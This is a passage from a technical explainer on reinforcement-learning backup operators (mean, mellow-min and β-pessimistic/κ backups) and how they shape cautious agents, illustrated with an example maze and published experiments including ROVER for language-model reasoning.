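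In 104 of the 155 environments (about two thirds), acting greedily on these values was optimal in every state. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, was also run for five million steps in each environment.

| Greedy choice on random-policy values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 per cent of the environments with the property and in 29 per cent of those without it. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that much of what deep reinforcement learning achieves on these benchmarks amounts to little more than one greedy step on random-policy values. To support this, they built an algorithm that tries each action, follows it with random moves to the end of the episode and averages the returns. It then commits to the action with the highest average and repeats from the next state. It found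 an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the environments.

Where the property fails, applying a few max backups to the random-policy values usually restores it. This amounts to assuming that the agent will choose well for the next few steps and act randomly afterwards. The effective horizon is a single measure of difficulty that combines the number of steps needed with the number of random trials needed.

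Acting greedily on random-policy values often works well even when the environment is stochastic. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) modified the same 155 environments so that each step had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the chosen one. In more than half of them, the greedy choice still achieved a return at least 95 per cent of the way from the worst possible to the optimal. This is an easier test than exact optimality, so the share is not directly comparable with the one for the deterministic versions.

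The two results suggest that random-policy values keep a good deal of information about goals, which min values lose as soon as the goal is more than one step away. Neither result shows that the mean backup makes agents safer, because an environment passes the test only if the mean agent's caution doesn't reduce its reward (or barely reduces it, in the stochastic version). The example maze would fail, because the best route for an agent that never errs goes over the Ledge.

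### Random policy valuation for language models

Acting greedily on random-policy values is provably optimal for one class of problems. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model that answers a mathematics problem. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The result of each action is certain, and each text can arise in only one way, so the states form a tree. At the end, a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting.

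Under these conditions, the random-policy value of a token is the probability that completely random text after it would end in a correct answer. That probability is positive if a correct answer is still reachable after the token, and 0 otherwise. So as long as some correct answer is reachable, choosing the highest-valued token keeps one reachable. The same holds at every later token until the answer is complete. Since all correct answers have the same reward, always choosing the highest-valued token is optimal. The min backup would be useless here, because one wrong continuation is enough to reduce a value to 0.

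A similar argument covers mazes with loops, provided that moves are deterministic, rewards come only at the end of an episode and γ is below 1. Suppose the mean agent's best action has a positive Q-value and does not end the episode. Because of the discount, the next state has a higher value than that Q-value, and the best action there has a Q-value at least as high as the state's value. The best available Q-value therefore rises with every move. The agent can never return to an earlier state, so in a finite maze it must eventually end the episode, and it does so with a positive reward. It does this in the example maze, but the argument does not guarantee the shortest route or the largest reward, and the agent gets only 0.81 there.

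ROVER, a training method by He and colleagues, is based on the theorem. Greedy choice always gives the same answer, so ROVER samples tokens with probabilities that increase with their Q-values. In a toy task with four correct three-letter sequences, Q-learning and the greedy version each settled on one, while the randomised version found all four and was always correct. An earlier paper, *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), had already linked the values of a uniform policy to methods that sample varied solutions in proportion to their reward.

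At full scale, ROVER has to depart a long way from the theorem. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a solution needs ten more specific ones, random text supplies them with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which no feasible amount of sampling could distinguish from zero. ROVER instead draws its training answers from the current model. It defines a token's Q-value as the change in the token's log-probability since the last round of sampling, multiplied by a temperature. The target for this value is the answer's reward, minus the average reward of its group, plus the mean Q-value over the whole vocabulary at the next position. The target still uses the mean operator, but the Q-values it averages no longer measure how likely random text is to succeed.

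With one attempt per problem, ROVER averaged 48.4 per cent over seven benchmarks on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters, while the best of four standard methods averaged 41.1. On the AIME 2024 competition, it scored 30.6 against 20.8. With 256 attempts per problem, its lead averaged 16.8 points over three competitions. On the four-billion-parameter version, ROVER was only slightly ahead with one attempt, averaging 36.5 against 35.3.

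He and colleagues also varied the weight of the mean term on the smaller model. Performance was stable for weights between 0.2 and 1. At 0, the model's answers became short and uniform, and its results with many attempts dropped sharply. At 5, the term outweighed the reward. The term therefore matters, but probably not for the reason given in the theorem. As ROVER defines Q-values, their average over the vocabulary falls when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens than before, so the term may work mainly by limiting that narrowing. He and colleagues acknowledge that the practical version is an approximation, and that the tree structure may not hold once a model uses tools or receives feedback along the way. They trained only on mathematical reasoning and number puzzles, with models of up to eight billion parameters.

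### Dilution

The 10⁻⁵⁰ is an extreme case of a general weakness. Suppose a task has ten steps with four actions at each. One action is correct, and the other three end the episode with nothing. The tenth correct action earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, moving into the first of these states is worth

(0.9 / 4)¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

under the mean backup, against 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 under max. Discounting accounts for very little of the difference. Most of it comes from the factor of 4 at each step, because a random agent finds the way about once in a million attempts.

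If everything else in the environment is worth exactly 0, the agent still goes the right way, because the greedy choice depends only on which value is larger. But any small reward nearby will distract it. The agent will prefer a reward of 0.00001 that ends the episode to a reward of 1, or even 30, at the end of the ten steps. Estimation error can also mislead it, since an error of one part in a million in a competing value is enough to reverse the choice. Laidlaw and colleagues analyze the general case with A actions and T steps, where the first correct action has a random-policy value of 1/A^(T−1). Acting greedily on the exact values is optimal, but an algorithm that estimates them from random trials needs about as many attempts as one that tries every sequence of actions.

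Long tasks do not always cause dilution. In another of the paper's examples, each correct action adds to a total reward that arrives at the end of the episode. A random agent collects part of that total, each correct action visibly raises the average, and the effective horizon stays short however long the episode lasts. The mean backup does poorly when a reward requires many correct choices in a row and the agent gets nothing for making only some of them.

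The mean backup also dilutes dangers, so a disaster that requires ten specific mistakes has almost no effect on the agent's first move. This is reasonable if the agent errs at random, since it will hardly ever make all ten, but less so if the mistakes tend to occur together, for example because a faulty sensor causes them all.

### Counting actions

The mean backup averages over the listed actions, so its values depend on how the designer has written the list. Suppose the designer adds a second action at the Ledge, "stumble left", that leads into the Pit exactly as "step left" does. The maze is unchanged, but the Ledge's value falls from 0 to (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. Max still gives 1 and min still gives −1, because a duplicate action doesn't change the best or worst value.

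Duplicates can change behaviour as well as values. If the designer lists the Ledge's move to the Goal three times and the move into the Pit once, the Ledge is worth 0.5 and Path 1 about 0.44. The mean agent then crosses the Ledge. Real action lists contain similar imbalances by accident. Several buttons on a game controller may do the same thing in a given situation. A designer who divides a robot's steering into a finite list of actions may choose finer steps on one side than the other, which gives that side more weight in the mean.

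The remedy is to weight actions by their probability instead of equally, so that duplicates share one weight. The values then describe a fixed policy other than the uniform one. Laidlaw and colleagues do this in 82 of their environments, using policies trained on human play or on similar environments, and their measure of difficulty predicts reasonably well how much starting from such a policy helps PPO. For caution, the right weights would be the probabilities of the agent's actual mistakes. Designers seldom know these probabilities, and the uniform average is appealing because it seems not to require them.

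### Avoiding places that only look dangerous

Even with a sensible list of actions and a short task, the mean backup undervalues states where few actions are good. Suppose a hall has ten doors, one leading to a reward of +1 and the other nine to −1. The mean backup gives the hall a value of −0.8, and moving into it is worth −0.72 after discounting. An agent that always picks the right door would earn 1 there, but the mean agent stays in a Refuge worth 0. The same fault makes it choose the wrong goal even when no door is harmful. If one door is worth 10 and the other nine are worth 0, the hall's value is 1, so the agent goes instead to a room where every door is worth 2.

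Applying a single max backup to the mean values fixes this. It values the hall at its best door, because it assumes that the agent will also choose well on its next move. In the example maze, however, the same correction raises the value of moving to the Ledge from 0 to 0.9 and the value of moving to Path 1 only to 0.53, so the agent chooses the Ledge again. Both the hall and the Ledge have a good exit beside bad ones. Whether the agent should avoid such states depends on how often it will actually take a bad exit, but the mean backup always assumes that it will do so as often as a random agent.

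## Mellow-min: a smooth scale from average to worst case

The mean backup assumes that every later action is random, and the min backup assumes that every later action is the worst available. Mellow-min covers the range between them with a single parameter, η, which the designer sets. It belongs to the mellowmax family of operators, which share one formula:

MM_η Q(s, ·) = (1/η) · log [ (1/n) Σ exp(η Q(s, a)) ]

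The sum runs over the n actions available in state s, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula takes the exponential of each scaled action value, averages the results and then undoes the exponential. If η is negative, exp(ηQ) is largest where Q is lowest, so the worst actions dominate the average.

Asadi and Littman proposed mellowmax as a replacement for the Boltzmann softmax, a value-weighted average that can have two fixed points. They focused on positive η, which puts the result between the mean and the max. In tests on 200 randomly generated decision problems, repeated backups with the Boltzmann softmax did not converge within 1,000 rounds on 8 problems, while those with mellowmax converged on all 200. Wang and Uchibe extended η to all real numbers so that one formula would also cover the pessimistic operators.

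*Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar, 2018) had already used the same formula with negative parameter values to average over an opponent's moves. The parameter describes a fully hostile opponent at −∞, a random one at 0 and a fully cooperative one at +∞. Mellow-min applies this scale to the agent's own later actions.

### The limits of the formula

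Let m be the lowest action value in the state. Taking exp(ηm) out of the sum gives

MM_η Q(s, ·) = m + (1/η) · log [ (1/n) Σ exp(η (Q(s, a) − m)) ]

When η is negative, no term in this sum is greater than 1, and the worst action contributes exactly 1. The expression in square brackets therefore lies between 1/n and 1, and its logarithm between −log n and 0. Dividing by η shows that

min ≤ MM_η ≤ min + log(n) / |η|

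As η goes to −∞, the gap shrinks to zero and the operator approaches the min. It approaches the max as η goes to +∞, by the same argument with the highest value in place of the lowest.

At η = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but it has a limit there. For small x, exp(x) is close to 1 + x + x²/2 and log(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Substituting these gives

MM_η ≈ mean + (η/2) · variance

where both the mean and the variance are taken over the action values, with equal weights. As η goes to 0, the second term disappears and the mean remains. Between these limits the result rises steadily with η.

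The rearranged formula is also the one to use on a computer. With η = −1,000 and a Q-value of −1, the original formula needs exp(1,000), which is too large for ordinary floating-point numbers. Subtracting the lowest value first avoids the problem. (For positive η, Asadi and Littman subtract the highest.)

Mellowmax is a non-expansion for every η because raising an action value never lowers the result, and adding a constant d to all the values raises the result by exactly d. If two lists of values differ by at most d in each entry, adding d to the whole second list makes it at least as high as the first everywhere, so the first list's result is at most d above the second's. The same holds with the lists swapped, so the two results also differ by at most d. Asadi and Littman wrote out their proof only for positive η, but this argument doesn't depend on the sign. Q-learning with mellow-min therefore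 converges to a single table of values, under the conditions given for non-expansions.

### Two ways to read the pessimism

Take a state with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1.

| η | Value of the state | Mean + (η/2) · variance | Weight on the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −0.1 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.37 |
| −1 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| −10 | −0.89 | −3.33 | 0.99995 |
| −∞ | −1 | – | 1 |

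The third column approximates mellow-min as the mean minus a penalty for variance. A state loses value when the choice of action matters a lot, because a careless choice could then do more harm. If all the actions were worth 0, the mean would be the same and there would be no penalty. The approximation works while |η| times the spread of the values is small. At η = −10 it gives −3.33, far below the value of the worst action. The variance here is across the agent's own choices, though formulas of the same shape also describe caution about chance outcomes.

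The other reading is exact. It imagines an adversary who will choose the agent's later actions. Choosing uniformly at random costs the adversary nothing, but departing from random play carries a fee. The fee depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the adversary chooses action a with probability p(a), the divergence from the uniform distribution u is

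KL(p ‖ u) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / (1/n) )

It is 0 when p is uniform and log n when p always picks the same action. For negative η, mellow-min is the lowest total the adversary can reach when the fee counts towards the total:

MM_η Q(s, ·) = min over p of [ Σ p(a) Q(s, a) + (1/|η|) · KL(p ‖ u) ]

To see why, let p* be the distribution that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(ηQ). Writing out the logarithms shows that, for any p, the expression in square brackets equals MM_η plus (1/|η|) · KL(p ‖ p*). A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary's best choice is therefore p*, which gives the mellow-min value.

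The last column of the table shows how often p* picks the worst action. At η = −1, its probabilities for the three actions are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which give an expected value of −0.58. Adding the penalty of 0.27 gives −0.31. At η = −10, the adversary picks the worst action almost every time and the penalty is about 0.11, which gives −0.89. The penalty is what makes mellow-min better behaved than the Boltzmann average, which omits it and would return −0.58 at η = −1.

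In a backup, this adversary controls every later step and incurs a penalty at each one. Wang and Uchibe write the learning objective in this form, with a sign change that turns maximising into minimising when η is negative. When η is positive, the adversary becomes a helper that maximises expected value minus the penalty. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) uses the positive version, in which the penalty keeps a policy from becoming too deterministic.

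In the games of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the adversary is an actual player, and they estimate its parameter from its moves. Fitting η to a robot's record of mistakes in the same way would work only if the worst action were always the most likely one, as it is in the adversary's play. A clumsy robot's mistakes seldom follow that pattern, so a negative η is better understood as a chosen safety margin than as a prediction of errors.

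### Where the example maze changes over

Solving the example maze with several values of η gives these state values:

| Place | η = 0 (mean) | η = −1 | η = −2 | η = −10 | η = −∞ (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 0 | −0.43 | −0.66 | −0.93 | −1 |
| Path 2 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.21 | −0.47 | −0.729 |
| Path 1 | 0.34 | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.60 | −0.81 |
| Start | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.73 | −0.9 |
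| Refuge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Greedy route from Start** | paths to Goal | paths to Goal | Refuge | Refuge | Refuge |

The agent stays out of the Refuge as long as Path 1 has a positive value. That value reaches 0 at η ≈ −1.54, and below this the agent hides in the Refuge. Above η ≈ 1.37, it takes the Ledge instead of the paths. It therefore takes the long, safe route for any η between about −1.54 and 1.37, a range that includes the mean and some mildly optimistic settings. In this maze, a negative η gives the agent no advantage over the mean.

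The values vary smoothly with η, but the agent's caution does not, because a greedy agent takes whichever route has the higher value. When the value of Path 1 falls below that of the Refuge, the agent switches routes abruptly and its discounted reward drops from 0.81 to 0.

Mellow-min corrects some of min's extreme behaviour. At η = −10 the agent still enters the Refuge in the original maze, but it would leave if the Pit's penalty were below about 0.17, whereas the min agent hides there however small the penalty is. Mellow-min also copes better with the one-way chute that traps the min agent. With the Refuge closed and the chute open, the mellow-min agent takes the paths until η falls to about −28.

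With the mean backup, greedy choices do at least as well as the assumed behaviour. This guarantee also holds for mellow-min, but it weakens as η falls. A greedy agent with accurate values earns at least the mellow-min value of its starting state, and that value falls to the worst possible return as η goes to −∞.

### A ceiling on goals

Under min, a goal more than one step away has no influence. Under mellow-min it has some, but by the earlier bound a state can never be worth more than its worst action plus log(n)/|η|. If one exit leads to a reward and the other to nothing, the state is worth at most log(2)/|η|, however large the reward. With η = −10, this limit is 0.07.

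The ceiling can determine what the agent does. With the Goal's reward at 1, the agent starts hiding at η ≈ −1.54. A larger reward lowers this threshold only slightly, because below η ≈ −1.75 the agent goes to the Refuge whatever the Goal is worth. In that range, a designer who finds the agent too timid can't fix it by raising the Goal's reward. Changing η, or learning rewards and punishments in separate tables, would address the cause.

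The effect of a large danger has no such limit. If the Pit's reward falls from −1 to −1,000, the Ledge's value falls almost as far. Mellow-min thus treats gains and losses very differently, and the difference grows with |η|.

### The 21-state chain

Wang and Uchibe tested the whole range of η on a row of 21 states. The agent can move left, move right or stop. Each end of the row gives a reward of −0.1, nothing else gives a reward, and there is no goal. They learned the state values for fifteen settings of η: 0, plus and minus infinity, and plus and minus each power of ten from 0.01 to 1,000.

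With negative η, the values covered a wider range than with zero or positive η, and the danger at the ends affected values closer to the middle. The slope from the ends to the middle became steeper as η fell. With small positive η, the danger still had some effect, visible as a bend in the curve near each end that flattened as η grew. Wang and Uchibe conclude that smoothing the max lets it carry information about danger, and that smoothing the min lets a designer adjust the strength of that signal.

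A short calculation for the two pessimistic landmarks shows how large the effect is. Suppose γ is 0.9. Under min, each step away from an end multiplies the danger by 0.9, so about 35 per cent of it is left after the ten steps to the middle. Under the mean, the value V of a state away from the ends satisfies

V(i) = 0.3 · [ V(i − 1) + V(i) + V(i + 1) ]

The solution shrinks by a factor of about 0.57 per step, so about a third of one per cent of the value at each end remains in the middle. Mellow-min lies between min and mean, but the mixture changes along the row. Near an end, the action values differ a good deal and mellow-min is closer to min. Further in, the differences become small, so |η| times the difference does too, and mellow-min acts more like the mean.

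The experiment compares value profiles and does not show that one setting produces better behaviour than another, because every setting except max gives the same greedy policy. For every η below +∞, values rise from the ends to the middle, so a greedy agent with accurate values moves inwards and then stops. Under max, the agent is indifferent except next to an end. Comparing behaviour requires a goal near a danger, as in the example maze, where the steeper profiles lead the agent to hide.

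### Rewards in different units

Max, min and mean do not care about the units in which rewards are measured. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, all the values become ten times larger and the agent behaves as before. Mellow-min lacks this property. For any positive constant c,

MM_η (c · Q) = c · MM_(cη) (Q)

so multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying η by 10. In the example maze, an agent with η = −1 takes the paths when the Goal and the Pit give +1 and −1. If they give +10 and −10, the same agent hides. The parameter has the unit of one over reward, and a setting such as "η = −10" means nothing until the rewards are known.

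A designer can deal with this by dividing η by a typical difference between action values. That difference must be fixed in advance, because the proof of non-expansion above would not apply if it depended on the current estimates. Value differences also depend on the discount factor and the length of the task, so an η that suits a short maze may be too strong or too weak for a long one with the same rewards.

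The sensitivity to scale can also be useful. With η = −10, a state with one harmless exit and one that brings a loss of 0.01 is valued at about 51 per cent of its worst outcome. If the loss is 1 instead, this rises to 93 per cent. The agent therefore treats small losses almost as it would under the mean and serious ones almost as it would under min. Many people would want this behaviour, provided that the designer has chosen η so that the change happens at the right size of loss.

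### Many actions, one of them fatal

The gap of up to log(n)/|η| between mellow-min and min is largest when only one action has the worst value. Suppose that one action in a state is worth −1 and all the others are worth 0. With η = −10, the state's value depends heavily on how many others there are:

| Number of actions | Value at η = −10 | Value with η multiplied by log n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.86 | −0.90 |
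| 1,000 | −0.31 | −0.90 |
| 100,000 | −0.02 | −0.90 |

With a hundred thousand actions, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, the fatal one barely affects the value. To bring the value back to −0.86, the designer would have to lower η to about −83.

The last column uses a correction from Mohammadpour and colleagues. They note that the KL divergence from uniform ranges from 0 to log n, where n is the number of actions, so a fixed parameter affects states with different numbers of actions unequally. Tuning the parameter for the whole task cannot fix this. Instead, they divide the KL penalty by its range in each state, which for mellow-min means multiplying η by log n. The gap to the min is then at most 1/|η| in every state. The operator is still a non-expansion because the new parameter depends on the state but not on the values.

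They tested the idea on a close relative of mellowmax that uses a sum instead of an average. In one test, the agent had to raise several numbers from 1 to a target, changing one number by 1 at each step, with a penalty of 1 per step. With the ordinary operator, the agent took very long to finish once there were more than six numbers, while with the corrected one it stayed fairly close to the shortest route. The ordinary operator rewards an agent for having many actions to choose from. Mellowmax does not, so the failure doesn't carry over to mellow-min, but the uneven strength of the fee does.

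Whether the correction helps a cautious agent depends on the mistakes it will make. If the agent makes mistakes at random, one fatal action in 100,000 is nearly harmless, and −0.02 is a better estimate than −0.90. If something steers it towards the fatal action, −0.90 is the safer estimate. As with the mean, the designer can replace the equal weights with the probabilities of likely errors, which Grau-Moya and colleagues' formulas allow.

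The gaps also build up from one backup to the next. Gan, Zhang and Tan (2020), in *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator*, proved that the Q-values for positive η end up at most

γ · log(n) / ( η (1 − γ) )

away from those of the max backup. For negative η, the same bound holds for the distance to the min values, with |η| in place of η. With γ = 0.9, the total can reach nine times the gap of a single backup, and with γ = 0.99, ninety-nine times. In the example maze at η = −10, the gap is 0.07 at the Ledge, 0.17 at Start, 0.21 on Path 1 and 0.26 on Path 2. It grows with distance from the Pit, so a setting that looks almost like min in a single state can be considerably milder over a whole task.

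### Choosing an action

Mellowmax turns a list of values into one number, which does not determine which action to take. Asadi and Littman needed a policy for SARSA, so they chose the most random policy whose expected value equals the mellowmax value. This policy has the Boltzmann form, but finding its parameter requires a separate numerical search in every state. Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, found that this search took too much computation for deep Q-learning. They also tried mellowmax for exploration and saw much worse performance, so they kept the usual ε-greedy rule and used the operator only in the learning target.

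With negative η, the recipe fails for a more basic reason, which is that mellow-min lies below the mean, so a policy whose expected value equals it has to favour low-value actions. The adversary's distribution p* has the same defect because it also favours these actions.

The greedy choice avoids this problem. Wang and Uchibe instead use a softened version of the flipped policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−ηQ), so that better actions are more likely. The same η then sets both how pessimistic the values are and how randomly the agent acts. On the Ledge, the agent would step into the Pit 12 per cent of the time at η = −1 and practically never at η = −10. Moving η towards zero to make the agent less pessimistic would also make its actions more random, and the two effects could not be separated by comparing results at different values of η. Using separate parameters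 for learning and acting avoids this.

### What research on positive η says about negative η

Nearly all experiments with mellowmax use positive η. The mirror rule

MM_(−η) (Q) = −MM_η (−Q)

shows which of their lessons apply to mellow-min. Anything proved about the values for positive η also holds for negative η once max and min change places. This covers convergence, the bounds on the gap, and the dependence on reward scale and on the number of actions. Results about behaviour do not carry over. The mirror image of an agent that picks the highest value is one that picks the lowest, whereas a mellow-min agent still picks the highest.

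The best value of η depends on the task. Gan and colleagues trained teams of agents in six combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft. In one scenario, the teams trained with mellowmax won 1 per cent of their games at η = 5 and 94 per cent at η = 200. In another, they won 98 per cent at η = 5 and 50 per cent at η = 200. Gan and colleagues attribute the low scores to oversmoothing, in which the averaged values fall far below those of the best actions. They expect it mainly where rewards are sparse or there are many actions.

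Their own operator, soft mellowmax, gives better actions more weight in the average instead of weighting them all equally. One pair of settings worked reasonably well across all six scenarios, but the operator is a non-expansion only for a narrow range of settings. In their counterexample, two lists of values differ by at most 45, but the results differ by slightly more. A pessimistic mirror image would give worse actions more weight and come closer to the min at the same η, but it would have the same restriction.

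Song and colleagues tested mellowmax in deep Q-learning on six Atari games, trying η = 1, 5 and 10 and reporting the best result. It scored higher than the max backup on all six, so an agent can evidently learn good behaviour from values deliberately set below the optimum. But too much smoothing was harmful. With the Boltzmann softmax, the score on Seaquest was 6,254 with a parameter of 10 and 272 with a parameter of 1. Mellow-min is on the opposite side of the mean from max, so it discards more of the information about good play than any setting in these tests.

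In *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025) study long sequences of choices by training agents that build proteins and other biological sequences one piece at a time. They call the shortfall below the best action "dilution" and show that soft mellowmax reduces its worst case from log(n)/η to log(n)/(α + η), where α sets how strongly the weights favour better actions. Their own operator mixes the weighted average with a sum. On the longest task, a protein of 237 amino acids, a mixture with a quarter of the full weighting found candidates with an average score of 2.95, against 2.05 for soft mellowmax. The best mixture varied on the shorter tasks. In mellow-min, the counterpart of dilution is that distant dangers fade, as they do under the mean backup.

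Jiralerspong and colleagues also prove that, for positive η, the KL penalty makes a policy robust to errors in the reward function. In mellow-min, η is negative and the penalty applies to the adversary's policy, so the theorem shows that the adversary is robust to these errors and gives no such guarantee for the agent.

Wang and Uchibe's experiments use negative η, and they report that the ranking of methods in their robot mazes was sensitive to the settings. There is little other evidence on tuning mellow-min. None of these experiments tried the log n correction or the soft version with negative η, and none varied η while keeping the agent's way of choosing actions fixed.

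## Weighing the best action against the worst

Mellow-min's parameter is awkward to set, because it has the unit of one over reward and its effect depends on how many actions the designer lists. The β-pessimistic backup avoids both difficulties by looking at only two of the available actions, the best and the worst:

V_β(s) = (1 − β) · max Q(s, ·) + β · min Q(s, ·)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the Boltzmann parameter of the same name. At β = 0 the formula gives the max backup, and at β = 1 the min backup. Any fixed β gives a weighted average of two non-expansions, so the values converge.

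Gaskett introduced the operator in 2003 in *Reinforcement Learning Under Circumstances Beyond Its Control* as a compromise between ordinary Q-learning and an older method that always plans for the worst outcome. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes his tests in a cliff world with random outcomes. The older method was so pessimistic there that it could do more harm than good. The new one was just as pessimistic at β = 0.5, although its agent reached the goal in some cases.

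### What β measures

Rearranging the formula gives

V_β(s) = max Q(s, ·) − β · (max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·))

so a state is worth its best action minus a share of the gap between best and worst. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies both the best value and the gap by 10, and the agent behaves as before. β is a pure number, and it can be read as the probability that the worst action will be taken.

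The number of actions doesn't affect a state's value, so duplicating an action changes nothing. If one action is worth −1 and all the others 0, the state is worth −0.1 at β = 0.1, whether there are four actions or a hundred thousand. But the operator also ignores the values of all actions except the best and worst. A hall with nine doors worth −1 and one worth +1 has a value of 0.8 at β = 0.1, and so does a hall with nine doors worth +1 and one worth −1. The mean and mellow-min give the two halls different values.

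The weight also controls how far rewards and dangers spread. Where everything else is worth 0, each step back multiplies a reward by γ(1 − β) and an avoidable danger by γβ. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these factors are 0.81 and 0.09, so rewards spread many steps back and dangers fade almost at once. The ten-step task on which the mean backup failed is worth 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12 at its start, about a third of its value under max. At β = 0.5 the two factors are equal, which may partly explain why Gaskett's agent was already so timid at that setting.

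### The example maze with β

At β = 0.1 the Ledge is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The other values depend on one another. At Start the best move is to Path 1 and the worst is to the Refuge, so

- Start = 0.9 × 0.9 × Path 1 = 0.81 × Path 1
- Path 1 = 0.9 × 0.9 × Path 2 + 0.1 × 0.9 × Start = 0.81 × Path 2 + 0.09 × Start
- Path 2 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × Path 1 = 0.9 + 0.09 × Path 1

Substituting the first and third lines into the second gives Path 1 = 0.729 + 0.1458 × Path 1, so Path 1 is worth about 0.85. Moving there from Start is worth 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the Ledge and 0 for the Refuge, so the agent takes the paths.

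| Place | β = 0 (max) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.40 | −1 |
| Path 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.24 | −0.729 |
| Path 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.38 | −0.09 | −0.81 |
| Start | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.17 | −0.25 | −0.9 |
| Refuge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Greedy route from Start** | Ledge to Goal | paths to Goal | paths to Goal | Refuge | Refuge |

The agent crosses the Ledge when β is below about 0.063, takes the paths when β is between about 0.063 and 0.65, and stays in the Refuge when β is higher. If the Pit's reward is −10 instead of −1, the two thresholds fall to about 0.009 and 0.37, so the agent responds to the size of the danger, as the mean agent does.

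Unlike with mellow-min, a large enough reward at the Goal always brings this agent out of the Refuge, as long as β is below 1. At β = 0.7, raising the reward from 1 to 1.4 is enough. The one-way chute into the Pit, which trapped the min agent when the Refuge was closed, traps this agent only when β is above about 0.96.

### An adversary who sometimes takes control

Klima and colleagues arrived at the same formula from an engineering problem. In a power grid or a transport network, one component may fail or come under attack, and the controller should already have a robust policy when that happens. They suppose that in each state an adversary takes the next action with probability ϰ, and that the agent takes it otherwise. (They write κ for the operator and ϰ for the probability.) An adversary who wants to hurt the agent picks the action with the lowest Q-value, which gives the target of their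 method Q(κ):

r + γ [ (1 − ϰ) max Q(s′, ·) + ϰ min Q(s′, ·) ]

With ϰ = β this is Gaskett's rule. The κ operator itself is more general. It allows any list of possible controllers σ, each with its own way of choosing actions and its own probability of being in charge, which may vary from state to state:

V_κ(s′) = Σ p(σ | s′) Σ σ(a | s′) Q(s′, a)

The first sum runs over controllers and the second over actions. A controller that acts at random contributes a share of the mean, and one that attacks contributes a share of the min. The attacker's choices come from the agent's own Q-values, so one table is enough and the agent can prepare for attacks without having seen one, but the designer has to supply the probabilities.

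Their second method, Expected SARSA(κ), replaces the max with the average over what the exploring agent would actually do:

r + γ [ (1 − ϰ) Σ π(a | s′) Q(s′, a) + ϰ min Q(s′, ·) ]

If the agent explores with an ε-greedy rule, this target is a weighted average of the max, mean and min. With ε and ϰ both at 0.1, the weights are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.1.

Klima and colleagues prove that if ϰ stays fixed, both methods converge to a single table of robust values, which differ from the ordinary optimal ones. For Expected SARSA(κ), the exploration rate must stay fixed too. They conjecture that it might also converge with ϰ fixed and exploration fading, but this is an open question. They also prove that if ϰ falls to zero during learning, both methods converge to the ordinary optimal values, provided that exploration in Expected SARSA(κ) also fades while the agent keeps trying every action. This is because,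 in the rearranged formula, the target differs from the ordinary one by γϰ times the gap between best and worst, so the difference vanishes along with ϰ. Letting ϰ fade therefore makes the agent cautious early in training but not at the end, much as SARSA loses its margin when exploration stops.

The proof for fixed ϰ requires γ below 1, but all their experiments use γ = 1. This is probably harmless because every move in those experiments carries a penalty and the adversary is seldom in control, so the agent keeps a good chance of finishing and the values stay finite.

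### The cliff and the puddles

The first test was the usual cliff-walking task. The second, called Puddle World, is a 6×6 grid in which two agents steer one robot from the top left corner to the bottom right. One agent can move the robot up or down, the other can move it left, right or two cells right, and either can choose not to move it. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping into a puddle gives −100 and sends the robot back to the start.

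With two agents, the target has to specify whom the adversary controls. Klima and colleagues assume that it controls at most one agent at a time, each with probability ϰ/2:

(1 − ϰ) max max Q + (ϰ/2) min₁ max₂ Q + (ϰ/2) min₂ max₁ Q

The subscripts show whose action each operator ranges over. The paper describes the attacker as all-knowing and moving last, but the formula as written puts the max inside the min, so the healthy agent can reply to the attacker's move. This makes the adversary somewhat milder than described.

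Q-learning learned a path of six steps. At ϰ = 0.01, Q(κ) also took six steps but kept further from the puddles, and at ϰ = 0.1 it took an even safer path of eight steps. The result at 0.01 is an advantage over max, because any positive ϰ breaks ties between equally short routes in favour of the safer one, which improves safety without adding steps.

Klima and colleagues then compared five methods, Q-learning, SARSA, Expected SARSA and the two κ methods, in three settings. In the first, every chosen action took effect. In the second, a random action replaced the chosen one 10 per cent of the time, and in the third, an attack did so equally often. They kept both the exploration rate ε and κ at 0.1. They measured the average return over the first 100 episodes in 300 trials and over 100,000 episodes in 10 trials.

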